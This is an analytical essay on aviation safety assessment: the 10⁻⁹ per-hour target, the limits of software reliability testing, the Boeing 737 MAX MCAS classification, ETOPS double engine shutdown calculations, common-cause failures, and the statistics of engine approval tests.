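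Software gets no failure probability in the fault tree. When a system has too many possible states to test, manufacturers rely on development assurance, which means controlling how engineers write and check requirements and review and test the program. The worse the effects of a failure, the more rigorous this work must be. It should reduce mistakes, but there is no accepted way to convert it into failures per hour. A calculated 10⁻⁹ for a computer-controlled system therefore covers physical failures of its parts but not errors in the program.

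The analysis also leaves out the crew's mistakes, which the FAA does not consider feasible to quantify. Analysts are allowed to assume that the crew will deal with a failure correctly if the crew can be expected to recognise it and dealing with it would not overload them.

### Why testing software cannot fill the gap

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, examined whether testing could supply the missing failure probability. They assumed a requirement of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. Software that just met this requirement would run for ten billion hours on average before failing. Observing one failure would take 1.1 million years with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

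Fixing faults during testing does not shorten the test enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment in which testers removed faults one at a time from six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages. If that trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement, and the last would take 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs, the estimated time for the last fault to appear ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

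Testing is feasible for systems that receive inputs rarely. If a system gets one input a month and a tester can run each in a tenth of a second, a system that just meets Butler and Finelli's requirement will fail once in 16 days of testing, on average. Reactor protection systems partly share this advantage. A flight control computer reads its inputs ten or more times a second, so testing it at normal speed saves no time.

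Butler and Finelli's view that manufacturers could rarely afford to test more than ten copies of such a system is now dated, because a million simulated copies running at normal speed could cover three billion hours in about four months. But the simulation would have to match the operational profile, and at a rate of one failure in a billion hours, situations that the testers never thought of could easily account for most of the risk.

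### Do separately written programs fail independently?

Another idea is to copy a method that works for hardware, by having several teams write programs to the same specification, running them all, and using the majority answer. Suppose each of three versions gives a wrong answer once in a million runs. If they fail independently, two or more will be wrong together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, that is about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. Butler and Finelli show how much this result depends on independence. Without it, the same three programs could have an hourly failure probability anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

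Physical separation and separate power supplies make independence plausible for hardware faults, but two programmers can still misread the same sentence in a specification or overlook the same awkward case. Knight and Leveson tested whether programs fail independently by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of inputs. If failures were independent, two typical versions would both fail on about one input in two million. Joint failures were far more common than independence would imply, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% level.

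Researchers have disputed the details of the experiment, though others have confirmed its conclusion. A second version may still be useful, since two programs may fail together less often than either fails alone. The experiment also used programs that were far less reliable than flight software. Butler and Finelli argue that any such experiment must, because otherwise there would be no joint failures to count. So although an experiment can reveal dependent failures in unreliable programs, it cannot establish that very reliable programs fail independently.

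They give an example of how an assessor could be misled. In it, each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year's test would have only an 8% chance of including a joint failure. An assessor who saw none and assumed that the versions fail independently would calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is over 300 times too low.

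### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX shows how the method can go wrong even when the software does what its designers intended. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when it was already high. Boeing added a function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. As first delivered, MCAS acted when either of two sensors indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight, which crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after a similar false reading, killing 157 people.

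Boeing had classified an unintended activation as a major failure, not a catastrophic one. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, explains why. Following FAA guidance, Boeing made the standard assumptions that pilots would readily recognise the movement of the tail, correct it at once and follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Boeing also had pilots assess the failure in a simulator, but the test reproduced only the movement of the tail. In the real flights, the same faulty sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

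Boeing had some evidence against the assumption but did not tell the FAA. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator in 2012 and found the result "catastrophic".

Classifying the failure as major rather than catastrophic meant that it was allowed to happen 10,000 times as often. If an activation occurs once in 100,000 hours, meeting the target of one catastrophe in a billion hours requires that no more than one crew in 10,000 fail to cope. Showing that would take 30,000 surprise simulator sessions without a crash. The classification also exempted the system from the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, so one bad sensor was enough to trigger it.

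The 737 MAX fleet's total flight hours at each crash can only be estimated here. Fortune (2019) reports 387 deliveries before the grounding. If Boeing delivered the aircraft at a steady rate over two years and each flew 3,000 hours a year, the fleet had flown about 0.8 million hours at the first crash and 1.2 million at the second. Published crash rates imply different totals. ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* reports industry officials' rough estimate of two catastrophic accidents per million flights, which implies a million flights. AirlineRatings gives 7.21 aircraft lost per million flights, which implies only 277,000. At two and a half hours per flight, 1.2 million hours is 480,000 flights, which falls between those two totals.

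Just before the first crash, the fleet had flown 0.8 million hours without an accident, which gave a 95% upper limit of 3.8 accidents per million hours. That is nearly 4,000 times the target for one failure condition, so the record was almost no evidence that the target had been met. If the systems together had exactly met their total of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the chance of at least one crash by then would still have been about 8%, so the count of one crash was not decisive evidence that they had missed it.

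The second crash was much stronger evidence because investigators already knew which failure to look for. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, the chance of a repeat in the next 0.4 million hours was about one in 2,500. Two crashes in 1.2 million hours give a point estimate of 1.7 per million hours. The 95% lower limit is 0.3 per million hours; at any lower rate, two or more crashes would have had less than a 5% chance. Even this lower limit is 300 times the target for one condition and three times the allowance for all systems.

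Yet MCAS seems to have met the numerical limit for the class that Boeing gave it. The NTSB describes three flights with unintended activations: the two that crashed, and the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, whose crew switched off the electric control of the tail and landed safely. Three in 1.2 million hours is 2.5 per million, with a 95% upper limit of 6.5 per million, below the 10 per million allowed for a major failure. The activation rate was therefore acceptable for a major failure, unless many other activations went unreported, but Boeing was wrong to classify unintended activation as major.

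### The FAA's estimate after the first crash

On 3 December 2018, five weeks after the Lion Air crash, the FAA completed a formal estimate of the remaining risk. It predicted 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years in a fleet of 4,800 aircraft if nobody fixed the problem, according to Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019). The House committee said the analysis assumed that 1% of crews would fail to follow the FAA's emergency instructions (FlightGlobal, 2019).

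At 3,000 hours a year, 4,800 aircraft could fly at most 650 million hours in 45 years, so the estimate implied at least 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ crashes per hour, 24 times the target for a catastrophic failure condition. If each aircraft flew for 25 years instead, the implied rate was 43 times the target. The estimate was still far too low. It implied a crash every 20 to 36 years for a fleet of 387 aircraft, but the second crash came 19 weeks after the first.

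The assumption about crews probably explains much of the gap. If 1% of crews fail to cope, there should be about 99 safe landings for every crash, but the NTSB's three flights include two crashes. Three flights are too few to establish a rate, and the crew of the first Lion Air flight had not received the instructions. But the FAA had little better evidence. Shepardson, reporting on a review by the Transportation Department's Inspector General, says the agency lacked quantifiable data on how pilots react to abnormal situations.

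Boeing replied that its own analysis had agreed with the FAA's, and that the instructions to pilots and the schedule for fixing the software followed the established process. The FAA said it had used other risk assessments to support the instructions and, later, the grounding. According to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*, the agency declined to discuss the December estimate with a National Academies panel that reviewed the method. The panel made 13 recommendations.

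After the second crash, engineers at the FAA suggested a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days, according to The Week's *FAA overruled engineers to let Boeing 737 Max keep flying, report alleges*. For 387 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year, that is equivalent to 1.5 crashes per million hours, close to the 1.7 calculated from the two crashes. Officials set the estimate aside because it lacked detailed flight data and managers had not reviewed it. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash.

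### A design tool or a prediction?

The best defence of the 10⁻⁹ target is that it is a tool for designers, so nobody needs to measure it. The FAA states in its circular that the values are not accident-rate goals, and that a calculation that meets them is some evidence of compliance but may not be enough. A single computer that fails once in 100,000 hours cannot meet 10⁻⁹, so the designer has to add another, separate its power and wiring, and make sure that hidden faults are found quickly. Designers can also use the calculation to tell which of two layouts is better, even if both results are wrong by the same factor.

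The FAA keeps the values because it judges that the combination of fail-safe design, calculation and engineering judgement has produced acceptable safety in service. The overall record supports that judgement. The agency testified in 2019 that the risk of a fatal US commercial aviation accident had fallen by 94% since 1997. Major disasters became less frequent, at least for US airlines, although Butler and Finelli had predicted that they would almost certainly become more frequent unless engineers changed how they designed and verified life-critical systems. Better training, navigation and maintenance presumably contributed too, so the fall in risk does not show how much the target helped.

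The defence is convincing for hardware, where the calculation starts from measured failure rates and the ban on single failures offers some protection if the calculation is wrong. It is weaker for hazards that depend on software requirements or on pilots. The target had no effect on the design of MCAS because the failure was classified, on the basis of an untested belief about pilots, as one to which the target did not apply.

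Under the 2024 circular, manufacturers must do more to check such beliefs. They must verify that crews will recognise the warnings, consult pilots and human factors specialists, and consider what happens if the response is late or wrong. Congress also told the FAA to emphasise documenting pilot response times. But once the manufacturer has done this work, its analysis may still treat the crew's response as certain.

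Vertical points out that regulators have no systematic process for checking a safety assessment's assumptions throughout an aircraft's service life, although they may revisit them after an accident. It proposes using operational data to keep the assessments up to date. That seems especially worthwhile for the electric air taxis to which EASA plans to apply the same 10⁻⁹. They have no long accident record from which to derive a target, and there is no particular reason to expect them to have 100 catastrophic failure conditions.

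Treating the number as a design tool also means abandoning it when experience contradicts it. Under the FAA's circular, a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if relevant experience indicates that the failure can occur. By that standard, the Lion Air crash was enough reason to stop treating an MCAS failure as merely "major", without waiting for a second crash to make the rate statistically clear.

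## How is the risk of losing both engines estimated from single shutdowns?

Regulators have more relevant experience for estimating the risk of losing both engines on a twin-engine aircraft than they had for MCAS, because if the engines fail independently, they can calculate the rate of double shutdowns from the rate of single ones.

### How much risk regulators allow

EASA starts from accident records. Modern jets have about 0.3 fatal accidents per million flying hours from all causes, and the agency wants twins that fly up to 180 minutes from an airport to do at least as well. It allots 1% of that total to complete loss of thrust from independent causes:

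0.3 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.01 = 0.3 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour

The remaining 99% has to cover everything else that can destroy the aircraft, including the loss of both engines from a shared cause. The accident rate comes from data, but the 1% is a convention, much like the figure of 100 failure conditions used to set the general target of 10⁻⁹.

For diversions longer than 180 minutes, the limit is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, a third of the limit for shorter diversions. EASA tightened it because engines had improved, and airlines now have lower shutdown rates than those the older limit was based on. Keeping the older limit would have allowed the longer flights to be less safe than the shorter ones had actually been.

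By the rule of three, showing directly that double shutdowns happen no more than 0.3 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour would take a billion flight hours without a double shutdown. Twins were making over 1,000 ETOPS flights a day in 2004, according to the FAA (2007). If each flight lasted ten hours, reaching a billion hours would take about 270 years. Showing that single shutdowns happen no more than 0.02 times per 1,000 engine hours takes 150,000 engine hours without a shutdown, which the same traffic would accumulate in eight days. Assuming that the engines fail independently makes it possible to estimate the double-shutdown rate from this much shorter record.

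### The calculation

EASA gives this formula for the probability, per flight hour, that both engines of a twin shut down from independent causes:

p = 2 × Cr × (T − t) × Mr × t / T

T is the planned length of the flight in hours, and t is the time needed to land safely after the first shutdown. Cr is the shutdown rate of one engine in cruise. Mr is its shutdown rate at maximum continuous thrust, the setting used when one engine must power the aircraft alone. EASA sets Cr at half the overall shutdown rate and Mr at twice the overall rate.

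In EASA's example, the overall rate is 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, so Cr is 0.005 and Mr is 0.02. The flight is 20 hours long. One engine stops after ten hours, and the aircraft then needs another ten to reach an airport. Either engine could be the one that stops, so the chance of a first shutdown is

2 × 0.000005 × 10 = 1 in 10,000

The chance that the other engine stops during the ten-hour diversion is

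0.00002 × 10 = 1 in 5,000

Multiplying the two gives one in 50 million flights. Dividing that by the flight's 20 hours gives 10⁻⁹ per hour, exactly the limit for long diversions.

The T − t looks odd at first, because an engine can stop at any point in the flight. But the aircraft is not always t hours from an airport. Suppose the time to the nearest one rises steadily from zero at departure until it reaches t, stays there for the middle of the flight, and falls back to zero at arrival. Adding up the diversion time over the whole flight gives

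t²/2 + t × (T − 2t) + t²/2 = t × (T − t)

Dividing this by T gives the average diversion time, which is five hours in EASA's example, not ten. The formula works for t up to half of T. If we ignore wind and the lower speed on one engine, an aircraft is always within half of T of its origin or destination, so EASA's example is the worst case for a 20-hour flight.

The factors of a half and two also cancel. With r for the overall shutdown rate, the formula reduces to

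p = 2 × r² × average diversion time

The FAA arrived at much the same expression in its 2003 proposal for new ETOPS rules. Its index of risk multiplies the length of the route by the average diversion distance and the square of the shutdown rate. The index applies to a whole flight, so it also rises when a manufacturer gives an aircraft more range. The FAA's earlier method considered only the maximum distance from an airport, so it treated a route that briefly reaches that distance the same as one that stays there for hours.

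EASA derived its limits for diversions up to 180 minutes from one such formula, in a 1984 working paper by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport. EASA's guidance graphs the resulting relationship between shutdown rate and diversion time but does not print the formula. According to Boeing's patent *ETOPS IFSD risk calculator*, about a dozen formulas underlie current regulations, and most regulations do not quote them because they are only rough approximations.

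### Shutdown rate and diversion time

A more ordinary case is a ten-hour flight that goes up to three hours from an airport, with engines that shut down 0.02 times per 1,000 hours. Cr is then 0.01 and Mr is 0.04, and

p = 2 × 0.00001 × 7 × 0.00004 × 3 / 10 = 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

This is a little over half of what EASA allows for diversions of that length. If airlines made 1,000 such flights a day, they would have about 146 single shutdowns a year and one independent double shutdown every 160 years.

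The same formula gives these risks for a ten-hour flight, in units of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour:

| Shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours | Up to 1 hour from an airport | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.5 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.02 | 0.72 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 0.004 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The risk of losing both engines depends much more on their shutdown rate than on the distance from an airport. Flying three hours from an airport instead of one multiplies the risk by 2.3, while halving the shutdown rate divides it by four. An aircraft whose engines have a rate of 0.02 is therefore safer three hours from an airport than one whose engines have a rate of 0.05 is at one hour. Because the risk varies with the square of the rate, if the true rate is three times the estimate, the risk is nine times as high as estimated.

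Squaring the shutdown rate also explains why the early limits were so strict. In the early 1950s ICAO recommended that no airliner fly more than 90 minutes from an airport unless it could complete the route with two engines stopped, and most countries limited twins to 60 minutes. Piston engines were up to 100 times less reliable than today's jets, according to ICAO's *EDTO Foundation* (2019), which would make a double failure up to 10,000 times as likely. With one shutdown per 1,000 hours, a twin on a ten-hour flight would lose both engines 1.8 times per million hours even if it stayed within an hour of an airport. That is six times EASA's current target rate for fatal accidents from all causes.

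For diversions beyond 180 minutes, the Joint Aviation Authorities, EASA's predecessor, proposed a maximum shutdown rate that fell from 0.014 per 1,000 hours for three-hour diversions to 0.01 for ten-hour ones. EASA's formula gives exactly these figures for a 20-hour flight and a limit of 10⁻⁹. The FAA preferred a single rate of 0.01 for all the longer diversions, to avoid reassessing the engines each time a manufacturer asked for a longer diversion limit. Its advisers had compared several versions of the formula and found under all of them that aircraft with engine shutdown rates of about 0.01 could fly practically unrestricted routes.

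Other risks are then much larger than that of two independent shutdowns. The FAA puts the historical rate of fires in cargo and baggage compartments at about one per ten million flight hours, which is 100 times the 10⁻⁹ in EASA's worst case. Not every such fire destroys the aircraft, but a long diversion gives a fire more time to spread.

### Checking the cruise and single-engine rates

The formula depends on two multipliers, a half for cruise and two for an engine working alone. Boeing gives data that allow a check, from one type of twin that flew 15.4 million engine hours between July 2005 and June 2008:

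| Phase of flight | Shutdowns | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours | Compared with overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 31 | 0.030 | 7.4 times |
| Cruise | 23 | 0.0018 | 0.44 times |
| Descent | 8 | 0.0063 | 1.6 times |
| All | 62 | 0.0040 | |

The cruise rate agrees well with EASA's figure of one half, and 23 shutdowns are enough to make the agreement meaningful. Half of the shutdowns happened in the climb, which took only about 20 minutes of an average five-hour flight. Engines run at higher power then, and maintenance mistakes tend to show up early. EASA's formula applies the cruise rate to the whole flight, so it leaves out the higher rate in the climb. This omission matters less than the high rate suggests, because an aircraft that loses an engine in the climb is still close to its departure airport, although the crew may spend time dumping fuel before landing.

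There is much less evidence for the other multiplier. Boeing assumes the remaining engine shuts down at twice its cruise rate, which is less than half of what EASA assumes. Boeing calls even this very conservative. It reports that engine manufacturers put the true ratio close to one, and that the remaining engine has never failed under the extra stress.

That absence is weak evidence, because airliners spend so little time on one engine. If each of the 62 shutdowns was followed by an hour of flight on the other engine, the fleet flew only 62 hours in that condition. With no second shutdown in 62 hours, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 48 per 1,000 hours, about 6,000 times the rate that EASA's multiplier implies for this fleet. The factor of two therefore has to come from test stands and from engines run at high thrust for other reasons. That factor could be far too low if an engine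 has a design fault that appears only after prolonged high thrust, like the one Rolls-Royce suspected in the Trent 1000.

Boeing also argues that the usual formulas overstate the risk by treating every shutdown alike. Of the 23 engines that shut down in cruise, five could have run again safely, for instance because the crew had responded to a false warning. A crew would not stop its only working engine because of a doubtful warning about an oil filter, and after a second failure it would try to restart the first engine. Boeing allows for this in its calculation, which treats each phase of flight separately.

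For a 9.1-hour flight that goes up to three hours from an airport, Boeing's equations and default values give a risk of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour. EASA's formula gives 6 × 10⁻¹¹ for the same flight and shutdown rate. In Boeing's version, nearly 30% of the risk comes from first shutdowns during the climb. Boeing sells twin-engine aircraft and openly wants regulators to allow longer diversions, so its choices deserve some suspicion. But both results are so far below 10⁻⁹ that the threefold difference between them doesn't matter in practice, provided that the engines fail independently.

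### When one cause stops both engines

Suppose that one shutdown in 1,000 has a cause that also stops the other engine. A twin whose engines each shut down 0.02 times per 1,000 hours has 0.04 shutdowns per 1,000 flight hours, and one in 1,000 of these gives

0.00004 × 0.001 = 4 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour

This is 24 times the risk from independent shutdowns on the ten-hour flight above, and 13 times EASA's allotment for such shutdowns. The allotment excludes shared causes, so this risk does not formally breach it. But if every such event were fatal, the risk would equal 13% of the total allowed for fatal accidents of every kind.

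Reliability engineers call this proportion the beta factor, written β. It is the fraction of a component's failures whose cause also disables the components meant to back it up. Including it in the formula gives, to a close approximation,

p = 2 × r² × average diversion time + 2 × β × r

The shared-cause term is proportional to the shutdown rate, while the independent term is proportional to its square. If β stays the same, halving the shutdown rate therefore cuts the independent risk to a quarter but the shared risk only to a half. As engines improve, the calculation for independent failures accounts for a smaller share of the total risk. With β at one in 1,000, shared causes are 24 times as important as independent ones at a rate of 0.02, and about 120 times as important at the 0.004 of Boeing's fleet.

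Diversion time does not appear in the shared-cause term. If both engines stop at once, an aircraft one hour from an airport is hardly better off than one three hours away, unless it can glide there. A limit on diversion time helps only when the shared cause acts slowly, for example when both engines are losing oil and one runs out well before the other.

For the two kinds of risk to be equal on the ten-hour flight, β would have to be about one in 24,000. No airline could demonstrate a value that low by counting shutdowns. Even if none of the 62 shutdowns in Boeing's fleet had a cause that threatened both engines, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that β is below about one in 21. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 would take 3,000 shutdowns without such a cause, or about 145 years at that fleet's rate.

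Total losses of thrust provide some more direct evidence. The FAA describes two twin-engine airplanes that ran out of fuel and landed without power. In the first case, in North America in 1983, the airline had loaded too little fuel. In the second, over the eastern Atlantic in August 2001, an Air Transat A330 had a leak that the crew did not know about, and it glided to the Azores. In March 2001, according to Defense Daily, a United Airlines 767 briefly lost power on both engines while climbing away from Hawaii, but the crew restarted them and turned back.

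The Air Transat case gives a rough rate. ETOPS flights by twins grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004. If the growth was steady and the flights averaged eight hours, twins had flown about 20 million ETOPS hours by August 2001. One complete and lasting loss of thrust in that time gives a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, close to the figure for a β of one in 1,000. The close match is partly luck, because a single event is compatible with rates from about 0.3 × 10⁻⁸ to 24 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Still, under the independent model such an event would be expected once in a century or more, and it happened within 17 years, from a cause the model doesn't include.

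### Sprey's calculation

Pierre Sprey, whom Defense Daily calls a statistical expert, made a similar comparison when an FAA working group proposed longer diversions. He assumed 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours and a three-hour diversion. For independent failures, he got a probability of 1.92 × 10⁻⁸. If one shutdown in 1,000 had a shared cause, the published probability was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, 1,668 times as high.

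These numbers need correcting. The article presents 1.92 × 10⁻⁸ as a rate per hour of engine operation, but it fits the probability for a whole eight-hour flight:

16 engine hours × 0.00002 × 3 hours × 0.00002 = 1.92 × 10⁻⁸

The other figure, 32 in a million, is 100 times too high. An eight-hour flight has a 0.00032 chance of a shutdown. If one shutdown in 1,000 has a shared cause that stops both engines, the chance of losing both that way is 0.32 in a million. One shutdown in ten would need a shared cause to reach 32 in a million. With the corrected figure, shared causes make a double shutdown about 18 times as likely as it would be without them, instead of 1,668 times.

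Sprey's conclusion still holds with this smaller increase, because an 18-fold increase from one shutdown in 1,000 is still very large. Dividing 0.32 in a million by eight hours gives 4 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, the same as the calculation above. Neither calculation provides evidence for the one in 1,000, which is an assumption chosen to show how sensitive the result is.

The same article points out that correlated failures threaten a four-engine Boeing 747 or Airbus A340 as much as a twin. Extra engines protect very well against independent failures, but they don't help if the aircraft runs out of fuel. The argument is therefore mainly against judging any aircraft by its shutdown rate alone, rather than against twins.

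### Design and maintenance rules

Regulators deal with shared causes through rules on design and maintenance, not in the probability calculation. EASA expects manufacturers to analyse whether damage from one engine could spread to the other, whether the extra load on the remaining engine could make it fail, and how fuel mismanagement or a mechanic's mistake could affect both.

In response to the two fuel exhaustions, the FAA required new aircraft to warn the crew if too little fuel remained to complete the flight, early enough that they could still divert. Dassault, which makes business jets, objected that training and good procedures would work as well. The FAA replied that these were not a long-term solution, because major leaks and loading errors like those that caused the two events might be too hard to detect through procedures alone.

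Another rule concerns the pumps that push fuel from the tanks to the engines. If they stop, an engine may still suck in enough fuel to keep running, but its own pump may not withstand hours of suction. The FAA knew of at least one such engine pump that had failed on a test stand. On an aircraft with that weakness, losing the tank pumps could stop both engines. Manufacturers must now keep the fuel pressure up through all but extremely improbable failures, or show that the engines can run on suction for the longest diversion. Boeing wanted the rule to cover only failures of the pumps' power supply, and the FAA refused.

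The FAA also limits dual maintenance, in which mechanics do the same job on both engines during one visit and can make the same mistake twice. An airline whose shutdown rate rises too high must look for common causes and report what it finds. If the FAA concludes that a series of shutdowns has a common cause, it may shorten the permitted diversion time or withdraw the approval.

This approach is reasonable, but the size of the remaining risk is unknown because no rule comes with an estimate of how much it should lower β. Rules written after an event also work best against a repeat of it. The low-fuel warning came more than 20 years after the first of the two fuel exhaustions, and twins of existing types could go without it on diversions of up to 180 minutes. Defense Daily noted that the working group's proposals also failed to require a new assessment when a manufacturer orders a modification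 to an engine type, although the change would affect both engines of every aircraft at once.

The best evidence about shared causes probably comes from investigating single shutdowns rather than counting them. In December 1999, a Malaysia Airlines 777 lost oil from both engines hours into a flight, and a few days later a Singapore Airlines 777 had a similar problem with one engine. In a shutdown rate, a failure like the Singapore Airlines one would count as a single event, the same as a bird strike. But an investigator who knew about the Malaysia Airlines flight would treat the Singapore Airlines failure as a warning that the same fault could stop both engines.

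## Should approval rest on the best estimate or on a confidence limit?

The calculated risk of two independent shutdowns rises with the square of the shutdown rate the regulator uses. The observed rate is the best single estimate. But when an engine type has had only a few shutdowns, the 95% upper limit can be more than twice as high, which makes the calculated risk more than four times as high.

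US regulators use the observed rate. Appendix K to Part 25 of the federal aviation regulations, the airworthiness standard for ETOPS, normally requires at least 250,000 engine hours from the world fleet, which includes every aircraft with the same airframe and engine, whether or not it flies ETOPS routes. The average shutdown rate over the latest 12 months must then be no higher than 0.05 per 1,000 engine hours for diversions of up to 120 minutes, 0.02 for up to 180 minutes, and 0.01 for longer ones. An engine with a rate between 0.02 and 0.05 can have the 120-minute approval only if the manufacturer lists corrective actions that would bring the rate to 0.02. CustomsMobile, a website that republishes US regulations, still showed the 250,000 hours and the 0.05 limit in September 2026.

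Appendix K does not require a confidence limit at any of these levels. EASA says it needs enough data to judge "with a high level of confidence" that the risk of losing all power is low, but it gives no percentage. It relies on engineering judgement, and on standard statistical methods "where appropriate".

### Good engines that fail and poor ones that pass

If a fleet flies its 250,000 hours within a year and has five shutdowns, its observed rate is 0.02 per 1,000 hours. That is low enough for 180-minute diversions, but the 95% upper limit is 0.042. An engine with a true rate of 0.04 would average ten shutdowns over those hours, but has a 7% chance of having five or fewer and passing. There is also a 38% chance that an engine with a true rate of 0.02 would have six or more and fail.

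The same calculation for all three limits gives:

| Limit per 1,000 engine hours | Most shutdowns allowed | 95% upper limit after that many | Chance of failing if the true rate is half the limit | Chance of failing if it equals the limit | Chance of passing if it is twice the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12 | 0.078 | 1% | 48% | 0.3% |
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.042 | 4% | 38% | 7% |
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.025 | 13% | 46% | 12% |

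The test is least reliable for the longest diversions, because they have the lowest limit on the shutdown rate and so the fewest shutdowns to count. A manufacturer that wants to be fairly sure of passing has to build an engine whose true shutdown rate is well below the limit.

Quality engineers call the chance that a good product fails a test the producer's risk, and the chance that a bad product passes it the consumer's risk. Both depend on which rates count as good and which as bad. If 0.01 is good and 0.04 is bad, the 180-minute test has a producer's risk of 4% and a consumer's risk of 7%, which are both fairly low. If anything above 0.02 is bad, the consumer's risk is as high as 62%, because an engine just over the limit will usually pass.

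The proportion of approved engine types that are bad depends partly on how many bad ones manufacturers submit, so it differs from the consumer's risk. If one new type in ten had a true rate of 0.04 and the rest had 0.01, only about one approved type in 130 would be bad.

The test can be weaker or stronger than the table suggests, because the rate covers only the latest 12 months. If a fleet took two and a half years to reach 250,000 hours at a steady pace, only the last 100,000 would count. To pass, it could have no more than two shutdowns in those hours, and an engine with a true rate of 0.04 would have a 24% chance of passing. The Boeing twins with 62 shutdowns in three years flew about five million engine hours a year. In a fleet of that size, an engine with a true rate of 0.025 would have only about a 1% chance of passing.

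A manufacturer can also wait for a year with few failures. An engine with a true rate of 0.04 has a 7% chance of passing in any one year of 250,000 hours, but a 19% chance of passing in at least one of three years. The real chance is somewhat higher because the average moves forward every month.

### What the uncertainty does to the double-shutdown risk

On a ten-hour flight that goes up to three hours from an airport, a twin-engine aircraft with a shutdown rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours has a risk of 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour of losing both engines to independent failures. EASA allows 3 × 10⁻⁹ for diversions of that length. If the 0.02 comes from five shutdowns in 250,000 hours, replacing it with the upper limit of 0.042 multiplies the risk by 4.4, to 7.4 × 10⁻⁹, which is well above what EASA allows.

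Another way to allow for the uncertainty is to average the risk over all the rates the engine might have, weighting each by its posterior probability. If an engine is equally likely to have a rate of 0.01 or 0.03, its average rate is 0.02, but the risk depends on the square of the rate. The average of the two squares is 0.0005, while the square of 0.02 is 0.0004, so the risk is 25% higher than for an engine known to have a rate of 0.02.

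For a real record the average requires a prior. The Jeffreys prior, a common choice when an assessor has no relevant earlier experience, is the gamma distribution with a = 0.5 and b = 0. After k shutdowns in T hours, the average of the squared rate is

(k + 0.5) × (k + 1.5) / T²

With five shutdowns, the average squared rate is 35.75/T², while squaring the observed rate gives 25/T². Averaging raises the risk by 43%, to 2.4 × 10⁻⁹, which still meets the target. About half of the increase comes from the prior, which raises the average rate from 5/T to 5.5/T. The rest comes from the spread of possible rates around that average.

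The average is the chance of a double shutdown in the next hour of flight, as judged by an assessor who does not know the true rate. A regulator who approved many engines with this record could use the average to predict their total number of double shutdowns, if the prior was reasonable. Using the upper limit for all of them would overpredict that total by a factor of three. To avoid approving a bad engine, however, a regulator needs the upper limit, which is the highest rate this engine could have without making its record surprising.

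Both corrections shrink as shutdowns accumulate. For three records that each have an observed rate of 0.02, they are:

| Shutdowns | Engine hours | Risk multiplied by, using the average | Risk multiplied by, using the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100,000 | 2.2 | 9.9 |
| 5 | 250,000 | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| 50 | 2.5 million | 1.04 | 1.6 |

### Military tests and nuclear risk assessments

Armed forces often buy equipment based on a demonstration test. The buyer and the manufacturer first agree on an acceptable failure rate, an unacceptable one, and the chances they will tolerate of rejecting equipment with the acceptable rate and of accepting equipment with the unacceptable rate. These four numbers determine how long the test must run and how many failures it allows.

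One of the standard plans in the US military handbook MIL-HDBK-781A sets the unacceptable rate at twice the acceptable one, with about a 10% chance of failing an acceptable product and about a 10% chance of passing an unacceptable one. For an engine with an acceptable rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours and an unacceptable rate of 0.04, the test would take 470,000 hours and allow 13 shutdowns. That is nearly twice the FAA's minimum hours, but the plan would pass an engine with an observed rate of 0.028, which would fail Appendix K. The extra hours mostly benefit the manufacturer, since an engine with a true rate of 0.02 would fail 10% of the time instead of 38%. An engine with a true rate of 0.04 would pass 11% of the time, slightly more often than under the FAA's test.

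Stating the risks in advance makes the most sense when the decision is hard to undo. An army that has bought 1,000 radios cannot easily return them, whereas the FAA can shorten an aircraft's approved diversion time after a bad year.

Nuclear regulators mostly use mean estimates. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Regulatory Guide 1.174, which covers changes to a plant's licence, compares the mean estimate of risk with numerical guidelines. Analysts also report a range around the mean and look for assumptions that could change the decision. The mean suits this purpose because a risk assessment adds up thousands of accident sequences, and the means of the parts add up to the mean of the whole. Upper limits do not add up this way, so a total that used one for every pump and valve would describe a plant in which nearly everything was unusually unreliable at once.

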